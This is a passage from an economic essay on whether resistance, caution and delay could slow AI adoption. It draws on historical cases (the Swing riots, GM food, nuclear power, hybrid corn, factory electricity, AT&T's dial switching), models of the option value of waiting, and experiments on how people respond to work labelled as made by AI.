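This comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected riots, or if some other factor led to both. Caprettini and Voth therefore also used a map of soil types. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and soil partly determines where wheat grows but doesn't depend on whether farmers fear riots. Parishes whose soil favored machines also had more riots, which is good evidence that the machines caused unrest.

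The machines were far from the only cause of the riots. About 5 percent of parishes had a recorded machine, so judging from the riot figures, about nine out of ten parishes with riots had no recorded machine, though the newspapers and surveys certainly missed many. Machines led to more riots where landowners had enclosed common land, and there was less rioting near manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other jobs.

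The army put down the riots. A special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and shipped about 480 men to Australia.

The laborers nevertheless had more success against machines than the Luddites did. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. An early abstract of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017) reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The published article's abstract omits this finding, so the finding deserves less weight than their evidence on what caused the riots. Steam threshers spread widely from about the 1850s, when many laborers were leaving for the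 towns.

The threshing machine was probably easy for farmers to give up. They paid local taxes that supported unemployed laborers, so a farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine saved on wages but might have to help feed the same men through the winter. By contrast, a Yorkshire mill owner who did without gig mills had to compete with others who used them.

### Frey's argument about political power

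The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), argues that political power decided whether resistance to machines succeeded. He expects resistance mainly to technologies that replace workers, rather than those that make workers more productive. For most of history, rulers feared angry craftsmen more than they valued cheaper cloth, so they often sided with the craftsmen. By the late eighteenth century, British merchants and manufacturers had far more influence and the government worried about falling behind foreign rivals, so it sided with the owners of machines against workers, most of whom couldn't vote.

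English law changed in roughly the way Frey describes. Judges had long treated employment as a priority and often supported petitions against machines. Later, Parliament ruled against spinners, wool combers and shearers who wanted to stop new machinery, and the army put down the 1779 riots in Lancashire and later the Luddites.

Frey's explanation overlaps with that of Desmet and Parente, because profits can buy political influence, but the two lead to different expectations for AI. If competition was decisive, workers who block AI in one country will lose business to another, whatever their political rights. If political power mattered most, workers who can vote have a much better chance of blocking AI than the Luddites had of stopping machines, and Frey thinks they might use their votes to do so. The Swing riots fit neither account perfectly, since the laborers had no political power and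 lost in court, yet many farmers went years without using the machines.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Private choice had a much larger role in Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) food, though shoppers did not generally dislike it at first. In 1996, the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway started selling paste made from GM tomatoes in clearly labeled cans, for less than ordinary paste. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans in three years.

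Public opinion turned against GM food while those cans were on sale. In 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that they could catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. That year, American exporters began shipping GM soybeans mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. In 1998, a researcher announced on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, a claim that the Royal Society later judged unfounded. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products that year, the other large British chains followed in 1999, and the tomato paste disappeared from the shelves.

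The official moratorium came at nearly the same time. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law required this. In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing, and they had enough support to do it.

It is possible to separate private choice from regulation fairly well, because each applied to different products.

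- **Food already approved.** The tomato paste remained legal in Britain, so its removal was the supermarkets' decision. They made it under pressure from customers and from campaign groups such as Greenpeace.
- **Food after 2004.** Shops could again sell newly approved GM food if they labeled it, but hardly any did. Private refusal outlasted the moratorium, although it depended on labels that the law required.
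- **Crops in the field.** European farmers have been able to plant almost nothing except one type of insect-resistant maize, which they grow mostly in Spain. More than half of the member states later banned even that. Here regulation was the main obstacle.
- **Animal feed.** European farmers feed their animals millions of tons of imported GM soy every year. Meat and milk from those animals need no GM label, and most shoppers buy them without knowing.

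Supermarkets made the refusal of GM food more complete than shoppers alone would have. *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, 2004) reports an auction in which French consumers bid real money. About 35 percent refused GM food at any price, 42 percent would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23 percent needed no discount. A supermarket has to choose one recipe for all these customers. GM soy or maize makes a biscuit only slightly cheaper, so keeping it wasn't worth losing up to a third of the buyers.

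Farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops. According to the industry group ISAAA, the worldwide area was 28 million hectares in 1998, 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019. Most of that was soy, maize, cotton and rapeseed, much of which goes into feed, fuel and cloth.

Refusals by buyers spread further for crops that people eat more directly. Monsanto stopped selling its GM potato in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers had rejected it. In 2004, the company shelved a GM wheat because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. No country approved a GM wheat for planting until Argentina did in 2020. So buyers far from the producers can hold back a technology for a decade or more if producers need their business and can't easily keep the two kinds of product separate.

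The refusal of GM food is the clearest case of a brake that came largely from private decisions, and it has lasted more than 25 years. But avoiding GM food cost a shopper perhaps a few cents, because most of the savings from the crops went to farmers and seed companies. If avoiding AI meant paying ten times as much for legal advice or tutoring, the 42 percent who would accept the technology at some price would matter much more than the 35 percent who would not accept it at any price.

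### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power had to act through elections, courts and licensing authorities. Households can't refuse nuclear electricity the way they refused tomato paste, because every power plant feeds the same grid. Austria's government had already built a reactor at Zwentendorf when 50.5 percent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it never opened. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham plant at a cost of about six billion dollars, but the county and the state refused to take part in the evacuation plan the plant needed for its license. It closed in 1989 without ever selling power commercially.

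Cost was at least as important as opposition in halting the growth of American nuclear power. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and ordered no others for about thirty years. The cancellations began well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast while interest rates and construction costs were rising. Cost and opposition are hard to separate, since safety rules and lawsuits raised costs, and high costs gave utilities less reason to fight for a plant.

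France started from an American reactor design and built more than 50 reactors in about two decades. Its central government chose the sites and owned the utility, so local opponents had few chances to stop a plant. South Korea also built many reactors of similar design, and its construction costs fell over time. The outcome depended much more on institutions than on how people felt about radiation.

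Refusing nuclear power has done harm in some countries. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 while it still burned coal, which causes far more deaths from air pollution than nuclear power does. Worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity fell from more than 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent. Reactors are vulnerable to opposition because they are large, expensive and easy to find, and can't operate without permission. Unlike software, chip factories and data centers are vulnerable for the same reasons.

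### Whether these cases are typical

Well-known refusals may not be typical. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases in which people had strong incentives to use a technology but held back. Its detailed studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Let's Think about Slowing Down AI* (2022), by its co-founder Katja Grace, gives a longer list that also includes GM food, human cloning, fracking and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population.

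Scientists, ethics committees, regulators and governments made most of the decisions in these cases, and very few of the cases resemble a consumer boycott. In two examples, shoppers and workers had no part in the decision. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would probably cool the planet cheaply, and a single rich country could pay for it, but no government has tried it on a large scale. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British researchers began the first trial that deliberately infected volunteers with the virus only in early 2021, when vaccines were already in use.

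Compared with this collection, nuclear power is typical, but GM food is unusual because customers and shops did so much of the refusing. The guilds and machine-breakers are also unusual because they fought for their own livelihoods, whereas most of the other refusals came from concern about safety or ethics.

The AI Impacts collection shows that people can refuse a technology for a long time even when a lot of money or many lives are at stake. In most of these cases, a small number of people had the authority to refuse for everyone else. The collection can't show how often refusals succeed, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people resisted, and nobody has a matching list of technologies that people disliked but adopted anyway.

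### Technologies that did not improve themselves

None of these technologies directly improved its own production. Gig mills raised the nap on cloth but did not help anyone design better gig mills. GM seeds multiply in the field, but each improvement has to come from a laboratory. Nuclear power comes a little closer, because breeder reactors can make more fuel than they use, but engineers still had to design and build every reactor, and few countries built breeders.

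None of these cases shows whether refusal can slow a technology that speeds up its own improvement. The shearers in Wiltshire and Somerset held out for years, and when they gave up, mill owners there could install much the same machine that Gloucester already had. If the machine had been improving itself in Gloucester's mills, the shearers' disadvantage would have grown every year, and they might have given up sooner. Avoiding GM food also stayed cheap because the crops improved slowly. Refusing AI could quickly become more expensive.

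On the other hand, a refusal might do more damage to a loop than to an ordinary technology if it reduced the money or experience that feeds improvement. GM food provides a little evidence of this. In a 2003 review for the European Commission, Lheureux and colleagues found that applications for field trials of GM crops in Europe had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, and that many companies had canceled research projects. But much of the work continued in the Americas, where farmers were still buying the seed. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing the lack of acceptance in Europe.

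## How new technologies spread and why firms wait

Most people who don't yet use a new technology may still adopt it a few years later, when the price has fallen or a neighbor's experience has convinced them. Economists usually describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as the last users join.

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of a new kind of seed across the United States. Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yields 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. The curve is a logistic:

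share of land planted with hybrids = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

*K* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed, and *m* is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. Griliches counted adoption in each area as starting in the year when farmers planted 10 percent of their corn land with hybrids.

The speed, *b*, determines how long the main part of the spread takes. If the ceiling is 100 percent, then as hybrids go from 10 to 90 percent of corn acreage, the ratio of hybrid to ordinary acres rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The ratio grows at the rate *b*, so this takes ln(81)/*b* years, or about 4.4/*b*. That is 4.4 years at a speed of 1, roughly that of Iowa, and 8.8 years at a speed of 0.5.

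If a third of buyers never adopt a technology, adoption cannot exceed 67 percent, however quickly the others move. Like any constant refusal rate, this fixed limit only delays growth that is accelerating. Caution slows adoption without lowering the limit, and its effect fades as the latecomers adopt.

Early adoption figures are very little help in predicting how widely a technology will eventually spread. For example, two technologies might spread at the same speed, with one eventually reaching 100 percent adoption and the other, which started a little earlier, stopping at 50 percent. The second can be at 4.8 percent when the first is at 5 percent, but it will be at only 33 percent when the first reaches 50 percent.

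### Why farmers differed

Some farmers adopted hybrid corn late because no suitable seed was available. Each hybrid suits only a certain climate and length of season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that parts of Iowa reached 10 percent adoption in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Seed companies went first where they expected the largest profits, and most southern research stations produced few useful hybrids until the mid-1940s.

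Once good hybrid seed was on sale, profit explained much of the difference in how quickly regions adopted it. A 15 percent increase in yield adds more bushels where yields are already high, and it is worth more to a farmer with more acres. Profit also explained much of the difference in how widely regions eventually planted hybrids. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted almost nothing else. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share leveled off at 30 to 60 percent, because hybrids weren't profitable on poor land without irrigation.

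Farmers were cautious too. Almost none planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time, and they took a while to believe the seed was better. Griliches argued that a large advantage is easier to notice, so farmers overcome their caution sooner where profits are higher. He could not fully separate the effect of profits from that of farmers' attitudes, since poor corn land and poor farmers were mostly in the same places.

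When low profit limits adoption, the ceiling also changes as the technology improves. Griliches expected better corn hybrids to raise it, and better AI should similarly attract firms for which today's systems aren't profitable. The ceiling would stay where it is only if those firms refused to use AI at any price.

### Electric motors in factories

Corn farmers could change their seed and keep the rest of the farm as it was, but factory owners found electricity harder to adopt. The economist Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of slow diffusion in 1990, when people wondered why computers had done so little for productivity.

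A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to each machine. At first, owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. They gained more once they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

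Steam engines provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900, according to Devine (1983). Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, nearly four decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) puts electricity's share at 80 percent by 1930. A logistic curve through that figure and David's figure of just under 5 percent in 1899 has a speed of about 0.14, at which the share takes roughly 30 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

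David attributed much of the delay to factories that were still worth running. An owner with a working steam plant had little reason to tear it down, so the new layout mostly came with new buildings. Power also had to get cheaper. Owners chose to wait, but there is little sign that they disliked electricity. The original census records of individual factories no longer exist, so the evidence is mostly national or industry-wide, and nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed.

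### AT&T's telephone operators

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. He allegedly suspected the local operator, a competitor's wife, of diverting his calls. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, opened its first dial service in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why it took almost 90 years from the switch's invention to replace them.

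Until the late 1910s, automatic switching equipment wasn't good enough to replace operators. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved money nor improved service. Besides connecting calls, operators helped confused callers, timed conversations and wrote billing tickets, and AT&T had designed its telephones, numbers and directories around them. To replace them, it needed new telephones and directories, a new way of billing, and customers who knew how to dial. Callers in big cities had asked operators for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial before callers could reach one themselves.

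Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why a company in this position may not automate even a single task. In a version with illustrative numbers, connecting and billing a call costs 85 cents if people do both. If a machine makes the connection but people still do the billing, the cost rises to 90 cents because the two fit together badly. If machines do both, it falls to 65 cents. Automating only the connection is a mistake however cheap the switch is, but automating everything takes a much larger investment.

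Even after AT&T had solved these problems, it needed decades to finish. Dial service covered 32 percent of its telephones in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. At that speed, about 0.12, going from 10 to 90 percent takes 38 years. Big cities gained most, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of customers. With 45,000 customers, more than a billion connections are possible. A few operators could easily handle the calls in a small town, so a machine saved little there.

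Some customers resented having to dial, and managers of local companies doubted that the equipment would be reliable. Newspapers reported the job losses, and Congress held hearings. All this seems to have delayed AT&T much less than the cost and the reorganization did. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross think that regulation, if anything, encouraged it to buy equipment, but a company with close competitors might have moved sooner. A few small independent companies used Strowger's switch long before AT&T did.

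### Shorter delays across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that a technology reached a country 47 years after its invention on average. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimate an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. In their data, the lag fell from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. On their trend line, a technology invented 62 years after another has half the lag.

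These lags measure arrival rather than widespread use. Poorer countries used the technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones. The mobile network figures count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The lags also include years when a technology was hardly worth having. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and find a lag of 37 years, but engineers spent much of that time making batteries better and cheaper.

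None of these studies divides a delay into exact shares, but their accounts support a rough comparison.

| Delay | Choice | Cost | Reorganization | Missing complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Small trials added a few years | Explains much of the difference in speed and ceiling | Almost none | No suitable seed in the South until the 1940s |
| Factory electricity | Little sign of dislike | Large, because old plants still paid | Large, because the best layouts needed new buildings | Cheap power and small motors |
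| AT&T's dial service | Minor, from skeptical managers and customers | The main cause in small towns | The main cause before 1919, along with poor switches | New telephones, numbers and directories |
| Technologies across countries | Not measured | Probably large in poor countries | Not measured | Power lines, roads and networks |

Most of these delays would not slow AI in the same way. A company with internet access can use a new model on the day of its release, and generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of the causes of delay, the need to reorganize applies most to AI.

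### The option value of waiting

A firm may also wait because the technology is improving quickly. The benefit of postponing a costly commitment until a better version arrives is called the option value of waiting.

Suppose a system costs *C* to install and the firm can't get the money back. The system's quality is fixed at installation, and it earns the same profit every year. *V* is the present value of those profits at a discount rate *r*. Better systems keep coming out, so *V* for a new buyer grows at a rate *g*, which is below *r*.

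If the firm waits another year, *V* rises by *gV*. But the firm receives its net gain, *V* − *C*, a year later, which costs it *r*(*V* − *C*). It should install when the two are equal, which gives

*V* = *C* · *r* / (*r* − *g*)

The table applies this to a $1 million project at a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Yearly improvement | Value at which to install | Yearly profit this requires | Wait after the project first breaks even |
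|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.25 times the cost | $125,000 | 11 years |
| 5% | Twice the cost | $200,000 | 14 years |
| 8% | Five times the cost | $500,000 | 20 years |

A project that just breaks even is worth nothing if the firm installs it now. The right to install it later is worth $250,000 today with 5 percent improvement and a 14-year wait, or about $535,000 with 8 percent improvement and a 20-year wait.

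Uncertainty makes waiting even more attractive, because a firm that waits can drop a project if its prospects worsen. In 1986, Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out the general rule for when to invest. If the project's value also fluctuates by about 20 percent a year, their formula raises the value at which the firm should invest in the middle case from twice the cost to about 2.6 times.

Of all the decisions firms make about AI, waiting to install it is the most like the fertility decline, because faster progress strengthens both. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, describes an "AI waiting paradox" in which progress makes AI more valuable but also gives firms more reason to put off installing it.

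Waiting slows adoption most for uses of AI that already pay, and the effect is weaker for projects that are still far from paying. If a project is worth half its cost today, the firm installs it after 28 years at 5 percent improvement and after 29 years at 8 percent, so faster progress makes almost no difference. If it is worth a tenth of its cost, faster progress brings installation forward from 60 years to 49.

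The formula also fails when *g* reaches *r*, because the firm would then wait forever. People bought personal computers throughout decades of very rapid improvement, because a computer could pay for itself in a few years and then be replaced. The rule applies to commitments that last much longer.

### What cuts the wait short

The simple rule assumes that the opportunity will still be there later. A competitor may take it first, and this risk works like a higher discount rate. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a rival wins the market, and that a firm is safe once it has installed its system. The value at which the firm should install then falls from 2 to 1.33 times the cost, or from 5 to 1.67 times when progress is faster. Competition therefore weakens the brake most where progress is fastest. Rivals can also give a firm a reason to wait, since it can learn from their mistakes,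 but only if one of them installs first.

Most firms also rent AI instead of buying it. A monthly subscription commits them to little, and the supplier often replaces the model with a better one. If improvements reach existing users automatically, a firm gains nothing by waiting for them. The $1 million project is then worth installing as soon as it earns $100,000 a year, which covers the 10 percent cost of capital. This threshold is the same whether AI improves by 2 percent or 8 percent a year.

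Reorganizing a company around AI is harder to reverse than subscribing to it. A company that has dismissed experienced staff, retrained the others and rewritten its procedures can't easily go back. If it also builds those procedures around employees who check every answer, and next year's systems work mostly unsupervised, it has to pay for a second reorganization. Waiting to reorganize therefore makes sense, even if the subscription is cheap.

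Firms can often separate the two by starting small, as the Iowa farmers did with their first few acres. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* concludes that a pilot is better than waiting if the firm learns enough about its own operations to cover the cost. Installing at once is best if the system is modular enough that the firm can later replace parts of it without redoing the rest. Suppliers therefore have good reason to make their products modular.

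Waiting could slow growth for a while, but unlike the fertility decline, it tends to correct itself. If enough firms wait, AI companies earn less and may improve their systems more slowly. Slower improvement gives firms less reason to wait. If the rate of improvement falls from 8 to 5 percent a year, all projects worth between two and five times their cost become worth installing immediately, and those purchases would help pay for new research.

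### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly enough to keep its effects gradual, even if the technology advances rapidly. They argue that AI has its effects when people use it, and that several slow steps separate a new capability from its use. They made this case in a 2025 essay and then in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, and they compare it to electricity.

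*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides from a World Bank conference, divides the spread of a new technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users then try it, and finally people and institutions adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. People's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas laws and institutions change slowly and unpredictably. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

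Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model can't remove limits outside the model itself. They also think that AI often speeds up work that wasn't holding anything back, because earlier technologies had already made it efficient. The slow steps that remain often exist because of regulation. These steps closely resemble the weak links that Jones expects to delay AI's largest gains.

They warn against confusing access with use. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI introduced its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. OpenAI soon raised that share sharply by having the software choose the model automatically. This supports part of their argument, since product design had been limiting the use of a capability that already existed. But it also shows that a company can sometimes remove such an obstacle with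 one update.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but doctors can simply ask a chatbot. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both figures are old by now, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on what counts as use.

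People who use AI on their own avoid much of the reorganization that delayed electricity and dial telephones, but they probably don't get the same gains. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still sees patients one at a time in the same hospital. Early factory owners also saved little when they installed electricity without changing the factory layout.

The AI Futures Project's more important argument is that the software loop needs only a few users. AI companies know how to use their own models, have them before anyone else, and face little regulation when they use them for research. If those models improve the next ones, slow adoption in hospitals and factories doesn't stop the loop, though it may reduce the revenue that pays for it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to improving itself in this way, and that even if it did, the outside limits would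 remain. They acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI learns to improve itself. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, they won't necessarily keep resembling those of earlier technologies.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where AI progress comes from. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that in *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers need experience from real use, so slow diffusion also slows research. They give the example of self-driving cars. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in a few hours, but carmakers needed more than two decades of gradually harder driving because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

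The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars have been slow to arrive because today's AI learns inefficiently from experience, whereas teenagers learn to drive within months. The argument is good as far as learning is concerned, since a system that learned as quickly as a teenager would need far fewer miles of practice. But regulators and insurers might still want a long driving record before they let it drive alone.

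## Experiments on whether people reject AI work

Seeing a machine perform well doesn't always persuade people to use it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked more than 2,300 people in five studies to bet on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well past applicants had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. Some first saw the results of 15 practice forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both, and others saw none. All of them then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth.

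The model was off by about 23 percentiles on average, and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. The same happened in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's results lowered confidence in the person in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues called this pattern algorithm aversion.

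Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45 percent of the way toward it, compared with 30 percent for those who thought it came from other people. The results were similar for forecasts of how high songs would chart and of whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

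Whether people reject an algorithm depends mainly on whether they have seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without showing anyone how the model had performed, and 88 percent chose its estimate over another participant's. Only 66 percent chose it over their own, so some apparent aversion to algorithms is overconfidence in their own judgment. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen no results also either preferred the model or were indifferent.

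Experts may be harder to convince. Logg and colleagues found that 70 American national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Professionals often decide whether their employer adopts AI, so their skepticism could matter more than the public's. But in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

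### The same work under a human or an AI label

Choosing the worse forecaster is a mistake because a forecast has a right answer, but people can choose a human painter without making a mistake. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) found that people preferred human to robotic labor more strongly for goods with symbolic value, which express something about their owner. They linked this to a wish for uniqueness, since people see human work as less interchangeable.

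Researchers can separate the value of the maker from the value of the work by giving everyone the same work and changing only the label. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art less when they thought AI had made it, even if AI had only helped a human artist. Such a preference needn't come from anything visible in the picture. Columbia Business School describes a test with 28 images. AI had made half of them in the style of well-known painters, including Gauguin and Warhol, and the rest were minor works by those painters. Participants generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could.

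People who judge art without labels don't seem to prefer human work. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 9,152 people looked at 50 pictures, and AI pictures were slightly overrepresented among their favorites. But people tended to assume that a human had made their favorites, and were 22 percentage points more likely to do so than their other guesses and the picture's general appearance would predict. People who disliked AI art chose fewer AI pictures as favorites, but were more likely to mistake the ones they chose for human work. Without labels, someone trying to avoid AI art may therefore buy it anyway.

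A label naming the source can also raise ratings of human work without lowering ratings of AI work. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline tested this with persuasive texts in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*. Readers rated the AI texts higher when they didn't know who had written them. Knowing the source narrowed the gap without reversing it, mostly by raising ratings of the human texts.

People who receive care partly want another person's attention. Zhang and Gosline describe a 2022 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which humans wrote all the consoling emails, but recipients thought less of senders who had supposedly used AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that messages from AI can make people feel heard, but that labeling them as AI weakens the effect. These results fit the idea that care will resist automation, but the results don't show how much more people would pay for a human, or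 whether people would prefer AI to nobody.

### Ratings and real money

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared what people think of AI writing with what they will give up to read it. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew that AI had. Participants then bid part of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. They were told that a price would be set at random, and that anyone who had bid at least that much would pay the price instead of their bid. Under these rules, bidders do best by bidding what the ending is worth to them.

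The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, a modest but clear drop. The average bid was about 18 cents, and the two groups' averages differed by only 0.2 cents. Both groups read for about the same time and offered to do about the same amount of typing for the ending. More than a third of participants said they valued human writing more, but the label made no clear difference even to their bids.

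The experiment is good evidence against a large discount for AI writing, but not against a small one. In the same data, a rating 0.28 standard deviations lower goes with a bid about 1.3 cents lower. By a rough calculation from the published results, the experiment can't rule out a drop of up to 2.5 cents, or 14 percent of the average bid. Participants also bid after they had become involved in the story, and some might not have started it if they had seen the AI label in a bookshop.

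Labels seem to matter more for music. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, first found that labels did not change how listeners rated electronic dance music. They then compared AI and human songs, in both dance and pop, in an experiment with 1,248 German speakers, described in their working paper *When Music is Made by AI*. Listeners liked the AI songs better, but when they knew that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop.

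One explanation is that the label changes the experience of listening. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes a study by Wu and Holmes in which people imagined less of a story while listening when they thought AI had composed the music, even if a human had. But in a small study of Singapore students, reported in PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music*, listeners responded to pop songs with more positive emotion when the label credited AI.

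### A market for computer games

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is probably the most direct test of whether people will pay for human work. Conlon and Schwardmann set up a market in which 1,025 Americans made or bought computer games. Makers started with a plain game, such as a version of Tetris, and improved it by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. They could play each version before asking for the next change. For the competing games, an AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and could not test the result. Buyers bid up to $1 to play the improved game instead of the plain one for at least a minute, with the price set at random, as in the story experiment.

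In the first study, buyers bid an average of 47 cents for games that AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games that people had designed. Conlon and Schwardmann also recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals. Buyers rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but bid 0.16 standard deviations less for them than for the AI's games. AI also scored higher on creativity.

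Amateur makers had predicted that their own games would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, buyers bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Human designers did no better when buyers knew that the designer would receive the amount they bid. The uninformed buyers hadn't already guessed which games were the AI's, since they gave the AI's games a 59 percent chance of having a human designer and the human games 58 percent.

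The two figures are nearly equal, but the margin of error on their difference, calculated from the reported statistics, is about 6 cents either way. A label penalty of nearly 7 cents therefore remains possible, which would be enough to cancel the AI's advantage. AI had written all the code even for the "human" games, so nobody in this market could buy a game made without any AI. People might pay a premium for one, since the label experiments found that they mark down art even when AI only assisted.

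Conlon and Schwardmann think their findings apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about books or music, where buyers follow famous names. They also acknowledge that buyers might pay more for work by someone they know.

### When buyers cannot check the quality

Crowdfunding backers pay for something that doesn't exist yet, so they can't try it first, as a player can try a game before bidding. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that disclosing AI use significantly reduced projects' performance. Backers may dislike AI itself, or they may take its use as a sign that the creator lacks skill. If the second reason matters more, the penalty should shrink as AI work gains a better reputation.

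Labels showing whether a human or AI wrote a text can also make people doubt their own judgment without making them prefer human work. An experiment described in Economist Writing Every Day's *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024) let readers buy a fact-check of a paragraph. Readers who were told whether a human or ChatGPT wrote it bought more fact-checks than readers who weren't told, but they didn't trust the human paragraphs more than ChatGPT's.

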